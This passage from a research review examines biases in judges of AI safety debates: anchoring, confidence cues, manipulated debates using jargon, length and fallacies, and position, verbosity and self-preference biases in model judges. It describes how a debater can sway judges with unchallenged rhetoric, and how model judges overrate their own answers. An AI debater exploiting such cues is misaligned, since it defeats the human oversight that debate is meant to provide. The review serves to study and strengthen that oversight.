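Experience on the bench therefore protected these judges only partly, at best. Wistrich and Rachlinski argue more generally, in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, that a judge's intuitive reactions can override careful deliberation. However, the magistrates had no opposing lawyer to tell them that a number was irrelevant, so the results don't show how much an alert opponent would help.

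Anchoring affects people whatever they want to be true. If a judge prefers one answer, expertise could make matters worse by helping the judge defend it. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a problem that is easy to get wrong. Suppose 200 of 270 people who use a skin cream get better, as do 80 of 95 people who don't use it. The users improved less often, at 74% compared with 84%, but the cream looks effective because 200 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers did better on a skin cream problem of this kind.

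The researchers then presented the same data as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Answers became less accurate and divided along political lines. The division was largest among the most numerate people, although it should have been smallest among them if poor numeracy were the cause. Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people used their skill selectively, accepting the first impression when it suited their politics and working out the percentages when it did not.

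Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Two of the original researchers found the same pattern in a new sample. An experiment on immigration policy with 746 people in Western Europe, considerably fewer than planned, again found that people made less use of their numerical ability when the evidence went against their ideology, but it found no evidence that highly numerate people were more polarised. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found motivated reasoning, but did not find more of it among more numerate people. A guest post on the website of the Cultural Cognition Project, which published the original working paper, questions whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication.

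It is therefore uncertain whether skill makes partisans more biased. The weaker claim, that skill does not remove the bias, has better support, since Ballarini and Sloman also found motivated reasoning. Testing competence on neutral problems may be a good way to choose judges for a dispute about sorting programs but a poor way to choose them for one about gun control.

Kahan and colleagues' participants also had to notice the right comparison themselves. In a debate, the honest side would point out the 74% and the 84%, and a numerate judge could confirm both in seconds. A judge who disliked the conclusion would then need another reason to reject it, such as doubt about how the study chose its cities, which is harder for a debater to settle with arithmetic.

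## How confidence, length, jargon and speaking order move human judges

Judges who cannot check an argument can still notice how confident a debater sounds, how much detail they give and whether they talk like an expert. These cues don't bear directly on the answer, so their effect belongs in the presentation factor of the formula for a verdict. But judges have some reason to pay attention to them, because people who know a subject usually speak about it more confidently and in more detail than people who don't.

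### When confidence is good evidence

In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), Pulford, Colman and colleagues tested how well this cue works when two people want the same outcome. Pairs of students tried to pick a culprit from nine photographs and earned the most if both chose correctly. Each student had a police-style composite picture, which they could describe to their partner but not show. One picture closely resembled the culprit and the other resembled nobody in particular.

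In a pilot study, people who had only a poor picture chose the right face 7% of the time. Students who had the same kind of picture but could talk to a better-informed partner for up to two minutes chose it 60% of the time. In an easier task with geometric shapes, the better-informed partner prevailed in 86% of trials and the other partner in 8%. The students with better evidence were also more confident, and Pulford and colleagues conclude that this confidence explains much of their influence. But in the face task, partners also compared ears and eyebrows at length, so what they said may have helped too.

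Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic. Pulford and colleagues would not expect it to work for a used-car dealer who promises that a car has five good years left, because the dealer wants to sell the car whatever its condition. A debater rewarded for winning is in much the same position.

Confidence stops being useful evidence when a debater has learned to sound certain every time. Suppose, for illustration, that advisers sound certain 80% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. Certainty is then twice as likely from an adviser who is right, so a judge who starts at 50% should move to 67% on hearing it. If a debater sounds certain whether right or wrong, the judge should stay at 50%, but one who keeps the old habit will still move to 67%. When both debaters sound equally certain, the two effects cancel. The risk of misleading the judge is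 greatest when an honest debater admits to real doubts and a dishonest one admits to none.

Confidence can also become misleading without anyone lying. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might tell a hesitant eyewitness that the witness had picked the right suspect. At trial, the witness would then sincerely and confidently identify the wrong person. *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* describes an experiment by van der Weele and Schwardmann in which people became more confident when they could profit from persuading others, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive.

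People may prefer an overconfident adviser even when they can see a record of that overconfidence. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the reasonably well-calibrated one. In the third, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each had made.

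Another person's confidence matters most to people who are unsure themselves. In two experiments with about 200 Americans each, Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, asked people to estimate a quantity, showed them someone else's estimate and confidence, and let them revise. When counting animals in a picture, people who were unsure moved 12 percentage points further towards a confident stranger's estimate than towards an unconfident one's, while people who were already sure moved only 5 points further. When predicting election results, the differences were 8 points for unsure people and 5 for sure people. Judges in the hidden-story experiments nearly always began close to 50-50, so they were probably more susceptible to confidence.

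People differ in how they judge expertise from confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation left little room for doubt.

### When an opponent exposes a confident mistake

Debate may keep judges from trusting confident claims too much, because an opponent can show that a claim is false. An experiment in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), as described in The Psychologist, suggests that this can work. People heard two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

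MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, had people choose between two opposing witnesses, which is closer to a debate. Credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence matched their accuracy, and neither alone explained the choices. Judging witnesses this way may take some maturity, since *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited badly calibrated informants but children of five and six did not.

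Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, give a reason to trust confident speakers. Someone who sounds sure commits themselves to the claim and suffers if it proves unreliable, often by losing reputation. An AI debater that a judge meets once has little reputation to lose with that judge, so this reason is weaker in a debate unless the mistake comes out before the verdict.

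How much exposure helps depends on how easily people can learn that the speaker was wrong. For *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun asked 377 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either very confident or unconfident, and either always right or always wrong. The table shows the adviser's influence, which is how far people moved from their first estimate toward the adviser's, as a share of the gap between the two. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

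| What people could learn about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The result after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| The result, if they gave up a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When feedback was free, people gave their lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Without feedback, they followed confident advisers whether or not the advice was good. When people had to pay for feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confidence therefore discouraged the checks that would have shown whether it was justified. Debate judges also have a reason not to check, because checking takes time and effort.

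The feedback in these experiments came from the researchers, so people had no reason to doubt it. In a debate, the judge hears about a mistake from an opponent who gains by alleging one, and the accused debater can deny it. The debate resembles the top row of the table if the judge can confirm the mistake, and may be closer to the bottom row otherwise.

Some kinds of confidence may also remain persuasive after a mistake is exposed. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people to choose between a confident and a cautious candidate as their partner for a task. Half read what the candidates had said about their performance in a practice round. The others watched videos in which the candidates talked about their backgrounds and showed confidence or caution only through posture, gaze and voice. Everyone then learned that both candidates had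 scored below average.

| How the candidate showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate before seeing the scores | Chose the confident candidate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 68% | 40% |
| In manner | 69% | 67% |

Tenney and colleagues explain the difference by plausible deniability. A candidate who claimed to have done excellently was plainly wrong, but one who leaned back and spoke in a firm voice had made no claim that the scores could contradict. In a further experiment, a confident manner did count against the person when it was clearly about something falsifiable.

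A written debate has no posture or voice, but prose can sound authoritative without stating how sure the writer is. If judges respond to an authoritative tone as people responded to posture, the tone could still sway them after an opponent has refuted several of the debater's claims. These experiments did not test that, but Pulford and colleagues found that confidence had similar effects whether partners spoke face to face or used instant messages, which is some evidence that the effects carry over to text.

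### Detective stories with one side manipulated

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues looked for such effects in debates between AI systems. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original story had found that person the most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets.

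The judges read the debate but not the story. Each side first set out facts that favoured it, then made its accusation, then rebutted the other side's case. The researchers instructed the debaters not to invent facts. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** the debater builds its later arguments around the facts in its opening statement.
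- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or forensic language that adds no substance.
- **Length:** the debater uses more words and adds another supporting reason.

Each story had 17 debates, one plain and 16 manipulated, for a total of 68. The manipulated debates included two versions of each technique for each side. Because the true and false sides received each technique equally often, the researchers could separate a preference for the manipulated side from a preference for the wrong answer.

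Liu and colleagues screened each manipulated debate by showing it to six language models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side, compared with its verdict on the plain debate, and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result is therefore probably larger than the effect of typical jargon or padding. However, a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked, and it could select for success with the actual judge, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

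The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific. Each judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit's accuser. The researchers excluded two people who failed a question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast, though their preregistered plan did not include the reading-speed rule. Of the remaining 369 judges, 297 had read a manipulated debate and 72 a plain one.

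### The size of the shift

The analysis uses logistic regression, a standard way of modelling a choice between two options. Call the side that speaks first A and the other side B. The model is

log odds of choosing A = α + βX

X is 1 if side A used a technique, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. The constant α is the general tendency to choose A, and β is the tendency to choose whichever side used the technique. If presentation made no difference, β would be zero.

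The estimates, α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, imply that 69.3% of judges choose A when A is manipulated and 52.0% when B is. Liu and colleagues report half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points, as the average shift towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). The estimate of β also implies that manipulation multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.44, so a side that would have persuaded 50% of judges without a technique would persuade 59% with one. This corresponds to a presentation factor of about 1.4, although the researchers measured the choices of many judges, not changes in any one judge's beliefs.

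No single technique had a statistically significant effect:

| Technique | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

All four estimates are in the same direction and none differs significantly from the others, so the study doesn't show whether length matters more than jargon. Length came closest to significance (p = .052 before correction for multiple tests), but the longer speeches also contained an extra reason, and a judge persuaded by that reason was not necessarily making a mistake. The anchoring technique is also hard to distinguish from good organisation, because a debater who keeps returning to established facts may simply be arguing well.

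The raw figures fit the model less well than the headline result suggests. Judges chose A, the first speaker, 70.8% of the time in the plain debates, 66.9% when A's case was manipulated and 49.7% when B's was, so A did no better with a manipulated case than with a plain one. The model assumes that a technique helps both sides equally, and therefore estimates that judges would choose A in 61.0% of plain debates. With only 72 judges, the observed 70.8% could be too high by chance. The gap between 66.9% and 49.7% is solid evidence that moving a technique from one side to the other changes verdicts, but it is less certain how much a technique helps a debater compared with plain argument.

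### Whether debate failed the test

The study compared manipulated debates with plain ones and found that presentation can still sway people who hear an opposing case. It had no consultancy condition, so it cannot show that debate is more vulnerable to presentation than advice from a single AI. An adviser using the same jargon with no opponent might well sway judges more. The title's claim that debate is "compromised" therefore goes further than the comparison supports.

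The experiment also gave the opponent no chance to respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Nobody pointed out the false dilemma or asked what the forensic terms added, although the case for debate depends on opponents making such challenges. The 8.6-point shift is best read as the effect of a technique that the opponent doesn't challenge. A fairer test of debate would let the opponent reply to the rewritten speech and measure how much of the shift remained.

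Judges in this study also had little other evidence to judge by, because they could not look up the story or verify a quotation. Rhetoric rarely misled the judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates, who had certified quotations, but that study did not manipulate style, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The techniques had almost no effect on overall accuracy. Judges were right in 37 of 72 plain debates (51.4%) and in 153 of 297 manipulated ones (51.5%). The researchers had divided the manipulation evenly between the two sides, so it helped the correct side about as often as it hurt it. In a real debate, the damage would depend on whether the dishonest debater used such techniques more often or more skilfully than the honest one. The researchers never manipulated both sides of the same debate, so we do not know whether the effects would cancel out.

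### The advantage of speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). The gap was wider in the plain debates (75% versus 32%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial order effect and write that they balanced the speaking order to rule out other explanations.

Speaking order was balanced only across stories, with the true side speaking first in two and second in the other two. The researchers never swapped the order within a story. Comparing the two orders therefore also means comparing two pairs of stories, and the stories differed greatly in difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the true side went first, and 51% and 29% in the others. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that the true side spoke first in the two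 easiest stories. The very small p-value does not account for this, because it was calculated as if verdicts did not depend on the story. The shift towards the manipulated side does not have this problem, since every story included manipulations of both sides.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. These figures come from the same verdicts as before, so they reflect the same tendency to choose side A and are not separate evidence of an order effect.

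The first speaker may have an advantage for other reasons too. When Pulford and colleagues recorded students discussing the photographs, the first answer suggested became the final choice about 2.5 times as often as not. In their third experiment, the partner with better evidence typically suggested an answer first. Speaking first in an ordinary conversation can therefore be a sign of knowledge, just as confidence can. In a debate, the rules set the speaking order, so the judge can learn nothing from it, but people may still respond to it out of habit. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to show the same debate to different judges in both orders. They routinely do this with model judges, which have position biases of their own.

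### Judges who noticed, and judges who looked at the carpet

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about biased argument. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed some, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11% correctly identified the technique.

The 88 judges who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others (p = .014). This is a correlation, and the order of the questions makes it hard to interpret. Noticing the manipulation may have helped some judges discount it, but judges who had just rejected one side might have been more likely to call that side biased.

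These judges were about as accurate as the rest (52% against 51%). A judge who recognises jargon can ignore it and still not know which suspect is guilty. When the manipulated side is the honest one, a judge who marks it down for its style moves towards the wrong answer.

No other personal characteristic clearly protected judges. Those who said they knew about the technique in their debate were just as likely to side with the debater using it as judges who didn't. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Those who called themselves very familiar with detective stories did worse than those who did not (42% against 58%), though the difference was barely significant and was one of many the researchers examined.

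The most promising correlation is between relying on physical evidence and judging correctly. Liu and colleagues sorted 242 written explanations by their main reason. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% (86 of 186) for everyone else. The researchers suggest that directing people's attention to such evidence might help, and raise the possibility of using checklists.

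Nearly all of the physical-evidence answers came from the two easier stories, and those stories disagree:

| Story | Cited physical evidence | Gave another reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missing quarterback | 12 of 19 right (63%) | 31 of 41 right (76%) |
| The diamond necklace | 29 of 34 right (85%) | 4 of 16 right (25%) |

The overall advantage of judges who cited physical evidence comes largely from the necklace story, where the decisive clue happened to be physical. Judges who thought about the heel marks in the carpet usually accused Fiona Duncan, while many of those who thought about opportunity focused on the colonel's large pockets. In the quarterback story, where the culprit is the missing player's mother, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than others. Citing physical evidence also did not protect judges from the manipulation, as those who relied on it sided with the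 manipulated debater 69% of the time across the manipulated debates.

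## Position, length and self-preference biases in model judges

Researchers can measure the effects of order, length and style much more easily in model judges than in people. A language model retains nothing between runs unless someone puts it in the prompt, so researchers can show it the same material with one feature changed and see whether the verdict changes. A person asked to judge a debate again with the two sides swapped will probably remember their first verdict.

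### How a model judge reaches its verdict

A model judge reads a single block of text that begins with a prompt explaining the task, the criteria and the answer format. The transcript follows, with labels such as "Debater A" and "Debater B". The model then produces a verdict, usually one letter. Some experimenters ask it to write out its reasoning first, and others ask for a score for each side or measure the probability the model gives to each letter.

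Bias can enter at every stage of judging. The wording of the prompt affects what the judge rewards. In the transcript, one side has to come first, one side may be longer, and the style or a label may show who wrote each side. When it gives its verdict, the judge may produce "A" more readily than "B", or score everything generously.

*Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model judge's verdict can depend on whether it sees a rule alone or with others. In one example, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this reply against a rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked the reply against the whole OpenAI Model Spec, which contains that rule. When judges in the study contradicted themselves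 like this, they were almost always more lenient about the rule when it came with others, and longer rulebooks made such contradictions more common. Prompts for debate judges often contain several rules too, such as to trust only verified quotations and to ignore repetition. A long list might lead judges to apply each rule less strictly, though the study tested single replies, not debates.

One problem with scoring is that some models tend to give higher scores than others. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) reports that three judge models used the scale differently when they scored identical pieces of interactive fiction. GPT-5.4-mini gave the lowest scores and also distinguished least between the systems it was judging, so a judge that scores low is not necessarily better at telling systems apart. Asking a judge to choose between two sides avoids this problem,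 since a tendency to score high or low affects both sides equally, but it allows position bias.

*Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the use of model judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 80% to 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% to 82% of the time. However, these figures measure agreement about which answer people like, so a judge that shared people's bias toward long, confident answers would score well. Zheng and colleagues also described position bias and self-enhancement bias, now usually called self-preference. Models have since become far more capable and tests have become stricter, with researchers now trying to hold the quality of the answers fixed while they change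 one feature.

### The swap test

Position bias means favouring an argument because of where it appears. An experimenter can isolate it by running the judge twice on each debate, swapping the positions of the two sides and keeping everything else the same.

Suppose a judge picks the true side in 80 of 100 debates when that side comes first, and in 60 of 100 when it comes second. Its mean accuracy is 70% and its order gap is 20 points. An experimenter who always put the true side first would report 80%, and one who always put it second would report 60%. If the same judge scored 70% in consultancy, the first experimenter would conclude that debate helps and the second that it does harm, both without justification.

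These totals do not show how many verdicts depended on the order. Both judges in this table were right 80 times with the truth first and 60 times with it second:

| Verdicts on the same 100 debates | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 60 | 40 |
| Right only when the truth comes first | 20 | 40 |
| Right only when the truth comes second | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong in both orders | 20 | 0 |

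Judge 1 gives the same verdict in both orders in 80 of 100 debates, and 60 of those verdicts are right. Judge 2 does so in only 40 debates, but is right in all of them. Someone who accepted only stable verdicts would be misled 20 times by Judge 1 and never by Judge 2, although they would have no verdict from Judge 2 in the other 60 debates. Experimenters therefore need to record the pair of verdicts on each debate as well as the two averages.

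Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of the favoured position from the overall figure, so 70% is a fair estimate of how well this judge would do if the order were random. Averaging does not correct the verdicts in debates that the judge gets wrong in both orders, perhaps because of a false belief or a preference for the longer speech. It also doesn't help decide a debate in which the two verdicts conflict, since each side gets one vote.

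If a judge reports probabilities, an experimenter can recover its unbiased odds by presenting the debate in both orders and taking the geometric mean of the two odds. Suppose the judge would give the true side odds of 1.5 to 1 without position bias, and coming first doubles a side's odds. The judge then reports 3 to 1 when the true side comes first and 0.75 to 1 when it comes second. The square root of 3 × 0.75 is 1.5, the unbiased figure. This works only if coming first multiplies both sides' odds by the same factor.

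Swapping is also harder in a debate than with two separate answers. If the second speaker has replied to the first, exchanging their speeches puts the reply before the speech it answers. The experimenter can run a new debate with the speaking order reversed, but then the arguments change too. Having both debaters write at the same time avoids this difficulty.

### Order effects in recent models

Yang and colleagues provide the widest set of measurements. They gave 20 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, pairs of answers that were close in quality and asked each model to choose in both orders. In some pairs, neither answer was the judge's own. The published results for these pairs imply the following rates of choosing the same answer both times:

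| Judge | Same answer chosen in both orders |
|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% |

A judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the same answer in both orders for 50% of pairs. Llama-3.2-3B almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so its choice depended on position in nearly every case. These pairs are a hard test because order should matter most when the answers are about equally good. The same judges would probably be more consistent in a one-sided debate.

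Other work finds that position bias persists. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates for a promotion, a university place or a loan, and most tended to prefer the candidate listed first. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) covers small open models at successive stages of training. All three trained versions of one model, OLMo-2, mostly answered "A" whichever order the options came in, so they performed near chance.

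Model judges can be sensitive to the order of the criteria as well as the order of the answers. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small models check 49 exchanges against legal and accessibility checklists. Changing the order of the checklist questions lowered agreement with the annotated answers by up to 25 percentage points. Scoring one side at a time therefore does not remove every order effect.

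In debates, Carro and colleagues' small Llama judge had an order gap of 41 points, twice as large as in the worked example. Their Qwen judge lost accuracy in both orders, which swapping the order can't correct. The favoured position also varies, and on subjective questions some model judges prefer the second speaker.

### Longer answers and the wording of the question

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer arguments regardless of their content. The cleanest test is to pad an argument without adding content and check whether the verdict changes. This is difficult because even a redundant example may make an argument clearer. Many researchers instead compare existing answers of different lengths, but judges may then prefer the longer answers because they are better.

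*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen as judges. Each model answered 620 questions from practising American physicians, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the advantage was between 1.66 and 3 places.

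Completeness was one of the five criteria in the judges' instructions, so they were told to reward something that usually takes more words. Ansari and colleagues also cite a more telling result by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), in which long medical responses still received high scores when matched with unrelated questions, which usefulness cannot explain.

A judge's preference for length can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, OLMo-2 chose between two stories. When the prompt asked which was "more creative", its preference for longer stories grew, with the length coefficient rising from 0.005 before training to 0.108 at the final stage. When the prompt asked which was "better", its preference for shorter stories grew, and the coefficient fell from −0.069 to −0.158. The other model, Zephyr, favoured longer stories under both wordings. An experimenter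 who measures a judge's length bias with one prompt and then uses another could therefore correct in the wrong direction.

Most debate formats limit the length of arguments, which prevents large differences, but a debater can still pad an argument up to the limit. A debater trained to win would learn to do this if the judge rewarded it.

### Self-preference and answers of equal quality

To demonstrate self-preference, an experimenter has to show that a judge favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. A judge may usually pick its own answers because they are better.

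Yang and colleagues tried to do this by matching answers for quality. The 20 models each answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two further models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. If two answers' average scores were within 0.25 points, the researchers treated them as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The measure of bias is

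β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of these pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs of answers by other models. One answer in each pair is designated the target, and ρ₀ is the share in which the judge chose the target both times. A positive β means that the judge favours its own work, and a negative β means that it favours other models' work.

| Judge | Chose its own answer both times (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Bias (β) | Accuracy on clearly unequal pairs |
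|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +0.090 | 86% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral, so "self-preference" is a misleading name for what most of these judges did.

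The last column gives each judge's accuracy on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Of the thirteen models that were right at least 80% of the time, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three had only a small bias. This supports the claim that a capable judge is not necessarily fair. Yang and colleagues call the six self-favouring models "Machiavellian judges", but the experiment did not test whether the models were pursuing any strategy.

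Yang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models are often more biased, but the evidence is weak. Across all 20 models in their figures, the correlation between a judge's accuracy on unequal pairs and the size of its bias in either direction is about 0.34, which is not statistically significant with so few models (p is about .14). The 13 most accurate judges scored between 81% and 87% on 100 pairs each, too narrow a range to show which was best.

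The method may also make weak judges look fairer than they are. Llama-3.2-3B has a measured bias of almost zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders, whoever had written it. Counting only choices that stay the same when the answers are swapped prevents position bias from being mistaken for self-preference, but it also hides any self-preference in a judge that mostly follows position. This would produce some correlation between ability and measured bias even if ability and actual self-preference were unrelated.

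The matching also has limits. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, more than twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. When three human experts grouped a deliberately difficult set of answers by quality, their groupings matched the automatic classification 79.8% of the time. If the two scoring models undervalue a certain kind of answer, a judge that writes such answers and rates them accurately will seem biased. The results for separate types of task are even less reliable, because the published tables give conflicting figures for the same models.

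### Eight judges who each overrated their own answers

Ansari and colleagues compare an answer's rank from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven models. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out and there is no need to match answers. In the table, a lower rank is better, and the ranks are calculated from the published differences and win rates.

| Model | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other seven judges | Difference |
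|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so there was no independent standard of quality. Even without one, the rankings show that the models placed their own answers about one place too high on average, because the places in a list of eight average 4.5 and the models gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4. Sol might still have been right to put its answers near the top when the other judges put them in the middle.

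The figures for individual models are harder to interpret. Opus ranked its own answers first almost every time, leaving little room to rank them higher, so its 0.97 may understate its bias. Qwen3.8-27B's small difference might reflect inattention rather than self-preference, because an inattentive judge moves answers towards the middle of the list, which raises those that belong at the bottom. Inattention cannot explain the results for Sol, whose answers were already near the middle, or Opus, whose answers it would have lowered.

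In three of the four model families, all but Google's, the model that the researchers classed as more capable had the larger self-preference. Four comparisons are too few to establish a trend, but they add to the evidence that choosing a stronger model does not fix judge bias.

The preference extends to related models. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues say they cannot separate family preference from preference for the exact model. But if models had favoured only their own answers, including their siblings' answers in the average would have roughly halved the effect. If every judge is weighted equally, the two published averages imply that a model ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and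 its sibling's about 1.2 places higher.

This points towards shared taste or shared beliefs more than self-recognition. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum page *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests that a judge marks an answer by implicitly answering the question itself and comparing the two. Two copies of one model will agree more often than two different models, so the judge will tend to mark its own model's answer correct. The same would happen if a person unknowingly marked their own earlier answer.

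### What happens when a label names the author

If self-preference comes from what a model writes, it should shrink when the judge sees none of the model's own prose. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models. Each model chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. A simple program could still identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

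Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the other judges also rated those selections highly, so much of the difference reflected quality. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, a bias of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. A judge that scores poor selections almost as highly as good ones can seem to favour its own work when its own selections are poor.

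The researchers then told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and this label was false half the time. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, and its true source had no significant effect on the score. Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores.

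Real names had a different effect in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A model may not recognise a name such as "gpt-5.6-sol" as its own, whereas "your own selection" is explicit. The medical judges also ranked eight answers side by side, while the story judges scored one selection at a time. Either difference might explain why the results differed. The medical judges favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden, so hiding the author's name is not enough to remove a preference based on the text itself.

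Labels can also create authority bias, which means giving an argument more credit because of its supposed source. Researchers can test for this by keeping the text fixed and changing only the attribution. Chae and colleagues cite a study by Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) in which judges gave the most credit to work attributed to an expert, followed by a human, a language model and an unknown author. This preference is sometimes reasonable, since experts tend to know more, but a debater could exploit it by claiming credentials the judge can't check.

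Style bias is harder to isolate, because rewriting an argument in a more authoritative style may also change what it asserts. The story experiment avoided this problem by removing the prose altogether. This controls well for style but makes the experiment less like a debate, where the judge relies almost entirely on prose.

### A judge's trained character

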